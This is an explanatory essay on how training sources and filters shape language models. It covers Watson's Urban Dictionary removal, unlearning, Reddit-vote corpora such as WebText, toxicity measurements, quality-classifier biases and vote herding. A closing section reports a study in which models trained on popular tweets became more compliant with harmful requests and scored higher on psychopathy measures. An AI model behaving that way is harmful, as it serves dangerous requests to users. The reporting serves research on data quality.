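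The scoring programs rated answers on factors such as dates, places, popularity and source reliability. Ferrucci and colleagues describe no score for whether an answer was fit to say aloud. The confidence threshold prevented some embarrassment, but it held back only answers that were likely to be wrong, so a rude answer with a high confidence score could still get through.

The team's measures of progress had the same gap. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) lists the most interesting ones, including accuracy, precision on the 70% of questions where Watson was most confident, and the dollar value of the clues it got right. All of them depend on whether answers were correct, so "bullshit" counted the same as any other wrong answer, such as "Toronto", and a swear word counted as a success if it was correct.

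Even if every swear word had been a wrong answer, a dozen of them could easily have gone unnoticed in the team's accuracy tests. The test sets could usually detect differences of at least 0.5%, which is about 18 answers on a set of 3,508 questions. The team also estimated how much accuracy it could gain by fixing a problem before working on it, and dropped problems that were too rare. Brown and colleagues give the example of clues with both male and female pronouns, where Watson had to decide which person the clue was asking about. These were extremely rare, so the team moved on. This approach was sensible for winning a quiz, but it favoured fixing common errors over rare ones that would be embarrassing on television.

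The procedure for choosing sources also relied on correct answers. Chu-Carroll and colleagues began with a copy of Wikipedia from August 2010 and looked for subjects on which Watson failed. One weakness was questions that gave a definition and asked for the word, which dictionaries could help answer. They added Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary, and later some other dictionaries.

The Watson team tested each new source by running the same questions with and without it. A question counted as a gain if the new source added the correct answer to the candidates, and as a loss if text from the source pushed the correct answer out. The team adopted sources that produced more gains than losses. Suppose a slang dictionary produced 40 gains and 25 losses, and also put swear words among the candidates for another 200 questions. It would still pass, because those 200 questions would count as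 neither gains nor losses.

These figures are invented, and nobody has reported whether Urban Dictionary went through this test. The procedure worked well for its intended purpose. The new sources, together with passages added from the web and changes to how Watson stored its sources, increased Watson's text from 13 to 59 gigabytes and its accuracy by 11.4 percentage points, from 59.0% with Wikipedia alone.

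### Filtering the answers or deleting the source

An output filter checks what a system is about to say without changing the system's sources. Lev-Ram doesn't explain how IBM's filter worked, and its effect would have depended on where the team put it. If it removed rude candidates before the final ranking, Watson could give its next-best answer. If it checked only the winning answer, Watson might have had to stay silent. Watson's television display also showed its top three answers, so a filter that checked only the spoken answer could have left a swear word on the screen as the second choice.

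Deleting a source removes everything that Watson could find only there, whether or not it is offensive. But it doesn't remove the same words from Watson's many other sources. These ranged from James Joyce to the blog Boing Boing, according to Baker's *The programmer’s dilemma*, an article adapted from his book about the project. Joyce's novels contain swearing that would be unsuitable on a quiz show.

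The table compares what each remedy would do on its own, assuming that the filter works from a list of swear words.

| Case | Filter only | Deletion only |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless slang term found only in Urban Dictionary | Watson can still use it | Watson loses it |
| A swear word that is also in Wiktionary | The filter blocks it | Watson can still say it |
| An insult found only in Urban Dictionary, with no swear word in it | Watson can still say it | Watson loses it |
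| A question about the meaning of a swear word | Watson can use the entry, but can't repeat the word | Watson has to rely on other sources |

Using both remedies covers the second and third cases, which may be why the team did so. It doesn't cover the first case, because Watson loses harmless slang along with the insults. That loss seriously undermined Brown's original aim in adding the dictionary, which was to teach Watson slang. It mattered less for the next project, because by 2013, Lev-Ram reports, he was training Watson to help hospitals with diagnosis.

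A blocklist of swear words suited Watson better than it would suit a modern chatbot. Watson's quiz answers were usually a name or a short phrase, often the title of an entry, so the most obvious danger from Urban Dictionary was an offensive headword. Watson was more likely to use an abusive definition of an ordinary word such as "women" as evidence than to give it as an answer. A chatbot that writes whole paragraphs could repeat the abuse, and the blocklist would miss it.

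### Why deletion was easy for Watson

Watson's documents were separate from the programs that searched them. A search index lists where each word occurs, like the index of a book. Once engineers remove a document and update the index, searches can no longer find that document.

The model that ranked answers may have retained a slight influence from the deleted source, because training would have set how much weight it gave to scores based on that text. But the team retrained this model routinely. Brown and colleagues describe regular tests of the whole system, called weekly runs, in which the team retrained the ranking models on more than 14,000 questions. An experiment on several thousand questions took a few hours on IBM's computer cluster. The team also tested new sources by running Watson with and without them, so it was used to removing a source.

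Some Urban Dictionary definitions may have remained in Watson after the team deleted its copy of the dictionary. IBM had expanded its dictionary entries with text from the web, as Chu-Carroll and colleagues describe. For each of the 100,000 most popular Wiktionary entries, a program searched Yahoo! for the term together with the word "define" and fetched up to 100 pages. It kept those with the term in their title or web address, and added their most relevant passages to Watson's store. Urban Dictionary's pages have the headword in both places, so some of its definitions could have reached Watson without anyone choosing the site as a source. Engineers could find such passages if they had recorded where each one came from.

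### Why it is hard for a neural network

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, the program adjusts the weights slightly for each batch of text, then discards the batch. What the model has learned from Urban Dictionary is spread across the same weights as what it has learned from everything else, so there is no separate store of documents to delete from.

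Subtracting the changes afterwards doesn't work either, even with a complete record of them, because each change depends on the ones before it. Suppose, for example, that a toy model has a single weight, which starts at 0, and that each text moves it halfway towards a target. An unwanted text has a target of 8, and the harmless text after it has a target of 2.

| Training | Weight after the unwanted text | Weight after the harmless text |
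|---|---|---|
| Both texts | 4 | 3 |
| Harmless text only | – | 1 |

The unwanted text moved the weight up by 4. Subtracting 4 from the final value of 3 gives −1, but a model that had never trained on the unwanted text would have ended at 1. The results differ because the harmless text lowered the weight from 4 to 3, but would have raised it from 0 to 1 without the earlier training on unwanted text. In a real model, this happens across billions of weights and a very long series of updates.

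The straightforward way to get a model that never trained on the text is to train a new one without it. Retraining was routine for Watson's ranking model, but for a language model trained on trillions of tokens it means paying most of the cost of building it again.

Developers can instead try machine unlearning, a group of methods for removing particular text's influence from a finished model. A common approach is to train the model further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text, while also training it on other material to preserve its abilities. This takes less computation than retraining, but it is hard to confirm that the knowledge has gone. A model may stop producing a definition but still hold enough information in its weights for a reworded question or further training to bring it back. In that case, unlearning has suppressed the definition, as IBM's filter would, rather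 than removed it, as IBM's deletion was meant to.

Unlearning one website would not stop a model from swearing, because swear words occur all over the web. A model that had never trained on Urban Dictionary would still learn "bullshit" from novels, forums and film scripts. Watson's store was smaller, but it still held Wikipedia and Wiktionary, which also contain swear words.

### Looking words up while answering

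In June 2026, Urban Dictionary announced a connector for AI assistants that brings back an arrangement close to Watson's. Urban Dictionary argues in its post that, without the connector, assistants guess when a word is too new or obscure for them. The connector, still in a test version at the time, uses MCP, a standard way of linking AI assistants to outside tools, and users have to set it up. It can also fetch the words of the day or a few random words.

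As with Watson, the definitions stay outside the model, and looking one up does not change the model's weights. Disconnecting the dictionary prevents further lookups, but definitions already fetched may remain in the conversation. The model also keeps whatever it learned about slang and swearing in training, including anything from copies of Urban Dictionary in its pretraining corpus.

Unlike Watson, the assistant can also judge whether a definition is a joke or an insult, and explain a rude word in polite terms. The announcement doesn't mention any filtering of the definitions, so unless the connector filters them anyway, the assistant has to keep abuse out of its answers. Requests for a random word are a harder test than ordinary lookups, because the user may get an entry they would never have looked up.

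## Corpora chosen by Reddit votes: from WebText to today's quality classifiers

IBM added Urban Dictionary to Watson as one source among many. OpenAI used Reddit users' votes to choose the whole pretraining corpus for GPT-2, a language model released in 2019. Reddit is a site made up of communities called subreddits, where people post links and vote each other's posts up or down.

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, OpenAI's paper on GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues write that they wanted text on as many subjects as possible, so that the text would include natural examples of tasks such as translation. Common Crawl was big enough, but many of its pages were unintelligible, and checking them by hand would have been too expensive. The team instead collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's score for posts, which they took as a rough sign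 that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

That gave them 45 million links. They dropped links from after December 2017, removed duplicates and cleaned the text. They left out Wikipedia because many tests of language models use text from it. The resulting corpus, WebText, had slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text.

The largest version of GPT-2 beat the best published results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them, and other developers copied its use of Reddit votes to choose training text. *WebText Background*, the documentation for a later imitation called OpenWebText2, praises Reddit for providing "decentralized curation by design". OpenAI did not release WebText, so most research on it uses OpenWebText, an open copy built with the same three-karma rule.

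### What a Reddit vote judges

A post's score is its up votes minus its down votes, according to *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020), which describes a large archive of Reddit posts. Reddit adds noise to the score to hinder spam bots, so a link near the three-point threshold can fall on either side by chance. A new post starts with one point from its author, so two more people could get a linked page into GPT-2's training text. A post with 500 up votes and 490 down votes would also have qualified, although almost half the voters voted it down.

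Urban Dictionary's volunteers at least had the definition in front of them when they voted, whereas Reddit users see a title and a link and can vote without opening the page. An insulting article can collect votes from people who agree with it and from people who want others to see how bad it is. The score combines both kinds of vote, and neither requires an opinion on the page's wording.

Voting on a post also takes place within a single subreddit, but OpenAI collected links from all of Reddit, so one successful post was enough to include a page. A racist page that scored 50 in a racist subreddit was included even if every other subreddit had voted it down. Posting a link repeatedly also improved its chances, as resubmitting a rejected definition did on Urban Dictionary.

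The rule selected a lot of news. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that the BBC and the Guardian each supplied about 1.5% of OpenWebText's documents, and that 1% of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75%. The links came mostly from busy subreddits such as r/politics and r/worldnews. Newspaper editors remove most insults and swearing before publication, so if such a corpus contains little offensive text, that might be due more to what Reddit users like to link to than to how they vote.

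### How much toxic text got through

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) made the most direct measurement of toxicity in a corpus chosen by votes, in *RealToxicityPrompts*. OpenAI gave them access to WebText, and they used Perspective API to score the documents in WebText and OpenWebText. They counted a document as toxic if its toxicity score was at least 0.5. The table gives the share of documents that reached 0.5 for each of several Perspective scores.

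| Perspective score | WebText | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Severe toxicity | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Profanity | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Insult | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Attack on identity | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Threat | 4.2% | 5.5% |

Each corpus has about 8 million documents, so the shares in the first row amount to roughly 340,000 toxic documents in WebText and 170,000 in OpenWebText. Gehman and colleagues found it notable that WebText had twice the share, since OpenAI had also blocked a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits. But OpenWebText has more threats and attacks on identity.

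Oddly, almost as many WebText documents count as severely toxic as count as toxic, while in OpenWebText the ratio is two to three. This could mean that WebText contains a batch of documents that score high on every measure, perhaps because of how OpenAI extracted the text. The paper doesn't discuss this pattern. Three of the researchers also judged 100 OpenWebText documents and agreed with Perspective 88% of the time, so shares as small as 2% or 4% could be inaccurate.

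The researchers then traced where the links had come from. At least 212,000 OpenWebText documents, about 3%, had been shared on subreddits that Reddit later banned or quarantined (restricted access to). Because WebText has no record of its links, they could check only the about 2.3 million of its documents that also appear in OpenWebText. At least 63,000 of these had been shared on such subreddits, including 40,000 on the quarantined r/The_Donald and 4,000 on the banned r/WhiteRights.

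The proportion is about 2.7% both in all of OpenWebText and in the part that overlaps with WebText. If OpenAI's list of blocked subreddits had kept many of these pages out, they should make up a smaller share of the overlap. The list is very unlikely to have included r/The_Donald, because Reddit quarantined it in June 2019, after GPT-2's release.

Pages shared on the banned and quarantined subreddits were, on average, substantially more toxic than the rest, but not all of them were hateful. Members of r/The_Donald also shared ordinary news articles, and the same article may have qualified through a mainstream subreddit.

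### What GPT-2 wrote

Gehman and colleagues tested whether a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, would itself produce toxic text. They first had it write 10,000 passages of up to 20 tokens without a prompt. Then they took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, cut each in half, and had GPT-2 continue each first half 25 times.

| Prompt | Highest toxicity score in 25 passages, on average | Chance of at least one toxic passage in 25 |
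|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 33% |
| Non-toxic | 0.51 | 48% |
| Toxic | 0.75 | 88% |

These chances are for 25 attempts, so the rate per passage is much lower. Without a prompt, a 33% chance corresponds to a rate of about 1.6% per passage, because 1 − (1 − 0.016)^25 is about 0.33. The same calculation gives 2.6% for non-toxic prompts, but the true average must be higher because some prompts are far riskier than others.

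The non-toxic prompts were also unrepresentative of ordinary harmless text. Half of the 100,000 full sentences were toxic, but only about 22,000 of the prompts were, so at least a third of the non-toxic prompts must have come from sentences that turned toxic in their second half. Such a prompt might break off just before an insult. A user who types an ordinary sentence would probably see less toxicity than the 48% suggests.

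GPT-1, an earlier OpenAI model trained on self-published novels, did worse, with a 60% chance on the non-toxic prompts. In a sample of sentences from those novels, 9.1% were toxic. Gehman and colleagues suggest that GPT-1 acquired its toxicity from the novels. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in ways other than their training text.

In a stronger test, the researchers trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 of OpenWebText's least toxic documents, and its chance of producing a toxic passage from non-toxic prompts fell from 48% to 23%. Further training on the most toxic documents raised it to 77%. All of these documents had passed the three-karma rule, so the rule had let through enough toxic text to make a model much more toxic.

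### The missing comparison

None of these measurements shows whether the votes removed toxic pages or favoured them. That would require knowing the toxic share of all pages linked on Reddit, including those whose posts scored below three. OpenWebText's toxic share was 2.1%, so the threshold would have roughly halved the share if 4% of all linked pages were toxic, and roughly doubled it if 1% were.

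Gehman and colleagues compare their results with an earlier estimate that 0.1% to 3% of online content is abusive or toxic, and suggest that the two corpora reflect the natural rate. But that estimate came from a study of Twitter, and short posts by the public are a poor baseline for a corpus full of news articles. One corpus also has twice the toxic share of the other, although both used the same threshold, so the threshold alone does not determine how toxic a corpus is.

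Researchers could still make the comparison, because the Pushshift archive includes posts with low scores. They could collect the linked pages that are still online and score them the same way as the rest. After Perspective closes, they would have to score both groups with another classifier.

### How votes trained GPT-3's filter

GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, needed far more text than Reddit's links could supply. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper on GPT-3, describes how OpenAI went back to Common Crawl and trained a quality classifier to decide which pages to keep. OpenAI used WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books as good examples, and unfiltered Common Crawl pages as bad ones. The classifier scored each page between 0 and 1 based on its words. A page that nobody had posted on Reddit could get in because it resembled pages that people had voted for.

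OpenAI did not use a fixed cutoff. It kept a page if a random number, drawn from a distribution in which small numbers are the most common, was larger than 1 minus the page's score. For a page with score s, the chance of being kept works out as

1 / (2 − s)^α

where α sets how strict the filter is. *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, used the same rule with α = 3. A page with a score of 1 always got in, a page with 0.5 had a 30% chance, and even a page with 0 had a chance of one in eight. Overall, the filter kept 24% of the pages.

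The Pile's filter took all its examples of good text from OpenWebText2, a corpus chosen by votes. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tested this kind of filter at six levels of strictness, collecting 40 gigabytes of text at each level. According to Gururangan and colleagues, the experiment showed that strict filtering made models worse at their tasks.

Neither filter had any examples labelled as offensive. If the estimate of WebText's toxic share is right, about 4% of the documents OpenAI took from it as good examples were toxic. The classifier might still have scored abusive pages lower, since they rarely read like newspapers or Wikipedia, but that would have been a side effect.

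### From popular links to popular answers

The votes behind most of today's open filters come from a different part of Reddit. In r/explainlikeimfive, or ELI5, people ask for simple explanations and readers vote on the answers. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing ways of filtering Common Crawl, used these votes as follows:

1. The developers took questions that had a score of at least 0, at least three comments, and a best answer with a score of at least 5.
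2. They joined each question to its highest-scoring answer and labelled the result as high quality. If answers tied, they took the longest.
3. They added 100,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly machine-written instructions and responses, to make 200,000 good examples in total.
4. They took 200,000 random web pages and labelled them all as low quality, whatever they contained.
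5. They trained a classifier with fastText, a program that learns which words and pairs of neighbouring words are typical of each label.
6. The classifier gave every page in the collection a score from 0 to 1, and the developers kept the top 10%.

This step and earlier ones that removed spam and duplicates reduced 200 billion documents to about 3 billion, a corpus called DCLM-Baseline. Votes on roughly 100,000 answers helped determine which pages to keep from almost the entire archive.

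Unlike WebText's voters, ELI5's readers judge writing on the page in front of them. The developers also compared several sets of good examples by training a separate model with 7 billion weights on the text selected using each set. The table shows each model's average accuracy on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Good examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 |
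| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

OpenWebText2, the set chosen by the three-karma rule, came last. The comparison doesn't show how much the ELI5 votes contributed to the winning result, because the developers report no version with ELI5 alone or with random answers instead of the top ones. The question-and-answer format might matter more than the votes.

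Later studies of the classifier suggest the same. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) found that the words that raised a page's score the most included "Why", "Answer:" and "Question:". Reddit ranked third among the sites the classifier favoured, behind two forums for physics and mathematics. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined pages that the classifier gave almost no chance of being high quality, and found that many were well written and informative. The paper suggests that the classifier had learned to treat news articles as low quality because they are not in question-and-answer form.

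Reddit votes have therefore led to opposite treatment of news. The three-karma rule filled WebText with news, while a classifier trained on ELI5 answers tends to discard it. Such a classifier could score an abusive forum thread written as questions and answers above a polite newspaper report.

DataComp-LM tested one filter that used a language model to judge whether each page was well structured, informative and free from harmful content, among other things. In a test with smaller models, this filter reached an accuracy of 28.6, compared with 30.2 for the ELI5 classifier, and took much more compute to run. The developers chose the classifier and relied on lists of banned websites and banned strings in web addresses to remove harmful content. They warn that these lists may still let harmful pages through.

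They also tested their finished model on RealToxicityPrompts, where it scored 0.07 for toxicity, against 0.09 for each of three other models of similar size. The lower score is mildly encouraging, but the models differ in many ways, and the developers would have had to run the same test on a model trained without the classifier to isolate its effect.

### Reddit scores in newer corpora

Reddit's own posts and comments can also serve as training text. *Dolma* includes 80 billion tokens of them. Its developers, at the Allen Institute for AI, removed comments with a score below 3, partly because low scores are more common on content that leads to emotionally charged arguments. They also dropped posts that moderators had removed or authors had marked as adult, and excluded 26,123 subreddits that were banned or had a lot of adult content. They then ran the remaining text through the same toxicity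 classifiers they used for web pages.

The developers tried two toxicity thresholds on web pages. The strict one removed 29% to 35% of the text, and the lenient one removed 5.5% to 7.3%. Models trained on the strictly filtered text generally did better, but the developers chose the lenient threshold because they needed the tokens.

The institute's later corpora dropped Reddit as a source for the main stage of training. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that adding Reddit text brought no consistent improvement. The institute took OLMo 2's web pages from DCLM-Baseline, so the ELI5 votes still influenced the selection, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that a stricter cutoff on the same classifier kept about 66% of those pages for a later stage of training.

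That cutoff was a score of 0.033. Developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of good and bad examples, but few real web pages look like ELI5 answers, so even selected pages can have very low scores. The score is useful for ranking pages but isn't the probability that a page is good.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a more elaborate use of the votes. Its developers trained a new classifier with the same two kinds of good example plus two collections of chatbot conversations, and applied it to 9.7 billion web pages. They sorted the pages into 24 topics and ranked them by quality within each topic. In one example, they discarded the bottom 40% of a topic and repeated the top 5% seven times. A page's score now affects both whether the model trains on it and how often.

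The Olmo 3 pipeline blocks spam and adult websites by address, and adult content is one of the 24 topics. Its account of web filtering includes no toxicity classifier like Dolma's. Reddit text returns in a later training stage, where it makes up 5.9% of the tokens. The developers picked subreddits on academic subjects and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the posts and comments as multiple-choice questions. The rewriting probably removes most insults, though that was not its purpose.

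Other developers have adopted the ELI5 classifier. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines it with a second one trained on examples that a language model rated as educational. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) tested the same mix of OpenHermes and ELI5 against good examples drawn from its own corpus. In September 2026, *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* still described DataComp-LM's classifier as one of the existing ways of scoring text. That classifier might be less useful for larger training runs, since Mohri and colleagues found that the unfiltered text eventually outperformed DCLM-Baseline too.

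*Tucano 2 Cool* scores pages in its Portuguese corpus separately for toxicity and quality, so a well-written page can still fail for being toxic. After running their quality filters, the developers set aside 2.9 million documents for toxicity, under 1% of the total.

### Whose writing the classifiers prefer

A quality classifier can also discard inoffensive writing because it differs from the good examples. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by rebuilding GPT-3's filter, with equal amounts of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books as good examples. They used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, and compared the scores with census data for the schools' locations.

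Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was small. A school's average score was one percentage point higher if home values in its area were double, or if the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. Combining the effects, the study's model predicts that a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and homes cost $800,000 would score about 12 points higher than one in a fully rural county where 20% have degrees and homes cost $100,000. Under The Pile's rule, raising a page's score from 0.30 to 0.42 increases its chance of being kept from 20% to 25%.

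These factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject and style also affected scores. Among opinion articles, one entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points. The filter gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news sites, so it did not select for accuracy. Reddit votes selected only a third of the good examples, and Wikipedia and the books may have caused some of these preferences.

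In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. They tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality, and most were more likely to keep texts in the English associated with white Americans than those in African American Language. A program that detects African American Language found it in 0.12% of documents in RefinedWeb, a corpus built without a quality classifier, but in about 0.01% of documents in DCLM-Baseline, which the ELI5 classifier had selected from similar pages.

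If the pages were alike before filtering, documents in African American Language were about a twelfth as likely as others to pass the ELI5 classifier. That is probably an overestimate of the harm to people's writing, because some of what the classifier removed was likely spam. When Deas and colleagues had native speakers check some of the documents that the program had identified as African American Language in another corpus, more than half contained no features of the variety, and many were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

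## Popular posts: what voters reward and what a model learns from it

OpenAI used Reddit scores to choose pages for WebText, treating a score as a rough sign of what people thought of a link. How people vote also depends on the votes a post already has and on the community it appears in. Both affect which texts become popular, and therefore what a model learns from them.

### How one vote affects the next

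A comment may have a high score because it is good or because people voted for it after others had. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, separated the two explanations with an experiment on a social news site where users voted each other's comments up or down. They gave one randomly chosen group of comments a fake up vote and another a fake down vote, and left the rest alone for comparison. Because the groups were chosen at random, differences in quality could not explain the later differences in scores.

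A fake up vote on a comment made people 32% more likely to vote it up, and it raised final scores by 25% on average. If 50 in every 1,000 readers would normally vote for a comment, 66 would after a fake up vote. Fake down votes had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013) explains in a blog post about the experiment, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that some people joined in with the down vote while others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run.

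The same groups of users cast a different proportion of up votes after seeing a fake vote, which suggests that it changed some people's opinions. The researchers found little sign that the fake votes had merely attracted a different crowd, such as people who vote up everything they read. The herding varied by topic and by whether people were reading the views of friends or enemies.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a similar experiment on Reddit, with a partly different result. According to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*, posts given a random up vote finished 11% above the untreated posts, and those given a random down vote finished 5.2% below them. So Reddit's users did not fully correct the down votes. Whether the random vote came immediately or after a delay made little difference.

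If a developer uses a vote threshold, luck will decide some cases. Under WebText's three-karma rule, a new post needs two more votes, so one stray vote supplies half of them even if no other voter copies it. Such luck helps offensive and inoffensive text equally, which makes their acceptance rates more alike and weakens the effect of any preference the voters have.

Herding could still favour offensive text if the people who find it first like it, as may have happened with Urban Dictionary's entry for "Aboriginal". The experiments don't settle this, because they measured the average effect on randomly chosen posts and comments, and probably few of those were abusive.

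### Whether toxic text scores higher

Kim, Guess and colleagues (2021), in *The Distorting Prism of Social Media*, found that toxic comments on the Facebook pages of news outlets generally got more likes than civil ones. They collected all 6.5 million comments on 11,305 news articles from 33 outlets over 11 days. Facebook has no down vote, so people who disliked a comment could not cancel out the likes of those who enjoyed it.

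On Reddit, toxicity slightly lowers a post's chance of a high score. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *The Language of Approval*, studied 11 million posts from 2020 in 100 subreddits. They compared posts in the same subreddit by users with similar records, and tested which features of the text made a post more likely to score in the subreddit's top quarter. An increase of one standard deviation in toxicity lowered the odds of this by about 5%, while the same increase in the proportion of questions lowered them by 29%.

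If a post has a 25% chance of reaching the top quarter, a 5% fall in the odds lowers that chance to about 24%. But most posts have a toxicity score near zero, so an openly abusive post may be several standard deviations above the average. At five standard deviations, the same rate of decline would lower its chance to about 20.5%. Under the formula for the offensive share, a developer who kept only the top quarter would then reduce an offensive share of 10% to about 8%. This extrapolation is rough and applies to large, mainstream subreddits, since the researchers chose the 100 that gave out the most gold, a paid award. Communities built around hostility to some group may vote quite differently.

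Likes and shares can also reward different things on the same site. In *The Politics Attention Makes*, Törnberg (2026) trained models to predict a post's likes and shares from its text, after allowing for the author's followers and the time of posting. On X (formerly Twitter), predicted likes rose with toxicity up to a Perspective score of about 0.14, then fell. On Bluesky, a similar site, they peaked at about 0.31. Both peaks are well below the usual thresholds for toxic text, so predicted likes were highest for mildly rude posts, not openly abusive ones.

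The 1% of posts on X with the highest predicted engagement were milder than usual, with a median toxicity of 0.039, compared with 0.065 for all posts. But Törnberg also looked at sharing alone, leaving out posts with links, and found that insults and attacks on identity raised a post's predicted shares, while respect and nuance lowered them. On Mastodon, a network of independently run sites, reasoning and nuance raised shares the most, though insults also helped a little. These tendencies are modest. On X, the correlation between predicted and actual engagement was only about 0.3 for likes and 0.24 for shares of posts without links.

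Reddit asks people to vote on whether a comment adds to the conversation, but it doesn't enforce this, and communities apply their own standards. *ValueScope* (2024) compared three science subreddits and found that r/shittyaskscience, which mocks r/askscience, disapproved less of toxic and rude comments than the two serious ones. So the same insult might pass a vote threshold in one subreddit and fail it in another.

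Whether voters split over a comment can depend more on the community's loyalties than on the comment's toxicity. Khare, Shin and Singhal (2026), in *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*, analysed 305,217 comments on six crises between the two countries, using a flag that Reddit puts on comments with many votes in both directions. The flag marked 11.7% of comments in general-audience subreddits but only 4.7% in subreddits aligned with India. The rates for toxic and non-toxic comments differed by just 0.8 percentage points.

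The flag shows only whether voters disagreed. If everyone in a community likes a hateful comment, it counts as uncontested, so the low rate of flagged comments in the India-aligned subreddits is not evidence of civility. Khare and colleagues also found that communities penalised both civil and hostile outsiders. A threshold on such votes would remove some polite disagreement along with the abuse.

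Votes may also influence what people write next, which would change the share of offensive text before anyone selects training data. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw especially toxic comments on a Facebook post wrote more toxic ones themselves. If likes push toxic comments to the top of a page, more people will see them and may write toxic comments too.

The evidence that approval encourages the original authors is weaker. Markowitz and Taylor (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, examined 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated American social network, and found only very small effects. When someone's hateful posts got more up votes than usual for that person, their next post was less likely to contain hate speech, but their posts over the following week contained more. Comments could also receive down votes, which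 weakened the link between up votes and hate speech in the following week. The researchers identified hate speech by a list of words, so some messages they counted may only have mentioned a slur.

### Training models on popular tweets

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested how popular posts affect language models. "Brain rot" is slang for the supposed effect of trivial online content on people. They used four already trained chat models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

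From a collection of a million tweets, mostly posted between 2021 and 2023, they selected two sets of 1.22 million tokens each:

- Popular short tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and a popularity above 500. Popularity was the total number of likes, retweets, replies and quotes, and only about 3% of tweets passed 500.
- Ignored long tweets had more than 100 tokens and a popularity of zero. They served as the control.

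The researchers continued pretraining each model on one of these sets, or on a mixture, for three passes through the text. They then trained each one on 5,000 examples of instructions and responses, because training on raw text weakens a chat model's ability to follow instructions. As a baseline, they trained the original models on the same 5,000 examples.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The science questions come from a school-level test, and the researchers prompted the model to reason step by step. The long-text score measures how well the model finds information in texts of about 4,000 tokens. For the harmful requests, GPT-4o rated how far the model complied, so a higher number is worse. The last two columns show personality trait scores, based on the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about what to do in everyday situations.

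| Popular short tweets in the mixture | Science questions | Long texts | Harmful requests | Psychopathy | Narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 | 47.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.1 | 28.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 39.3 | 21.8 |
| 0% (only ignored long tweets) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 | 21.9 |
| No tweets | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 | 33.5 |

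The science score fell steadily as the proportion of popular short tweets rose. Compliance with harmful requests jumped when that proportion was somewhere between 20% and 50%, then stayed level. The personality trait scores followed neither pattern. Psychopathy rose from 2.2 in the original model to 39.7 after training on the control set, which contained only ignored long tweets, and was lower with the half-and-half mixture than with the control. Narcissism exceeded the original model's score only when all the tweets were popular and short.

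The gap between popular short tweets and the control was much smaller for Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B than for Llama. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, the gap on harmful requests was nearly as large as Llama's. Each cell of the next table gives the number for popular short tweets first, then the number for the control.

| Model | Science questions | Harmful requests | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57.2 / 72.1 | 88.8 / 68.0 | 75.7 / 39.7 |
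| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.5 / 88.0 | 44.4 / 43.2 | 1.1 / 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 31.4 / 38.1 | 88.0 / 71.2 | 12.2 / 4.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.4 / 90.3 | 46.4 / 39.0 | 2.1 / 0.8 |

Reasoning scores fell by between 4 and 15 points in all four models. The personality result comes almost entirely from Llama. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B scored close to zero for psychopathy whichever tweets they were trained on, so the results don't show that training on popular posts generally makes models score higher for psychopathy.

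The damage to Llama was hard to undo. Xing and colleagues trained the damaged model on ten times as many instruction examples, but its science score remained 17.3 points below the original model's. They found that many of its wrong answers contained no reasoning, even though they had prompted it to reason.

### How much of the damage came from popularity

Long tweets that nobody liked or answered are an unusual control. A developer would be more likely to choose between popular tweets and tweets in general, or between tweets and ordinary web pages. For these comparisons, Xing and colleagues trained Llama on random tweets and on pages from the filtered web corpus C4.

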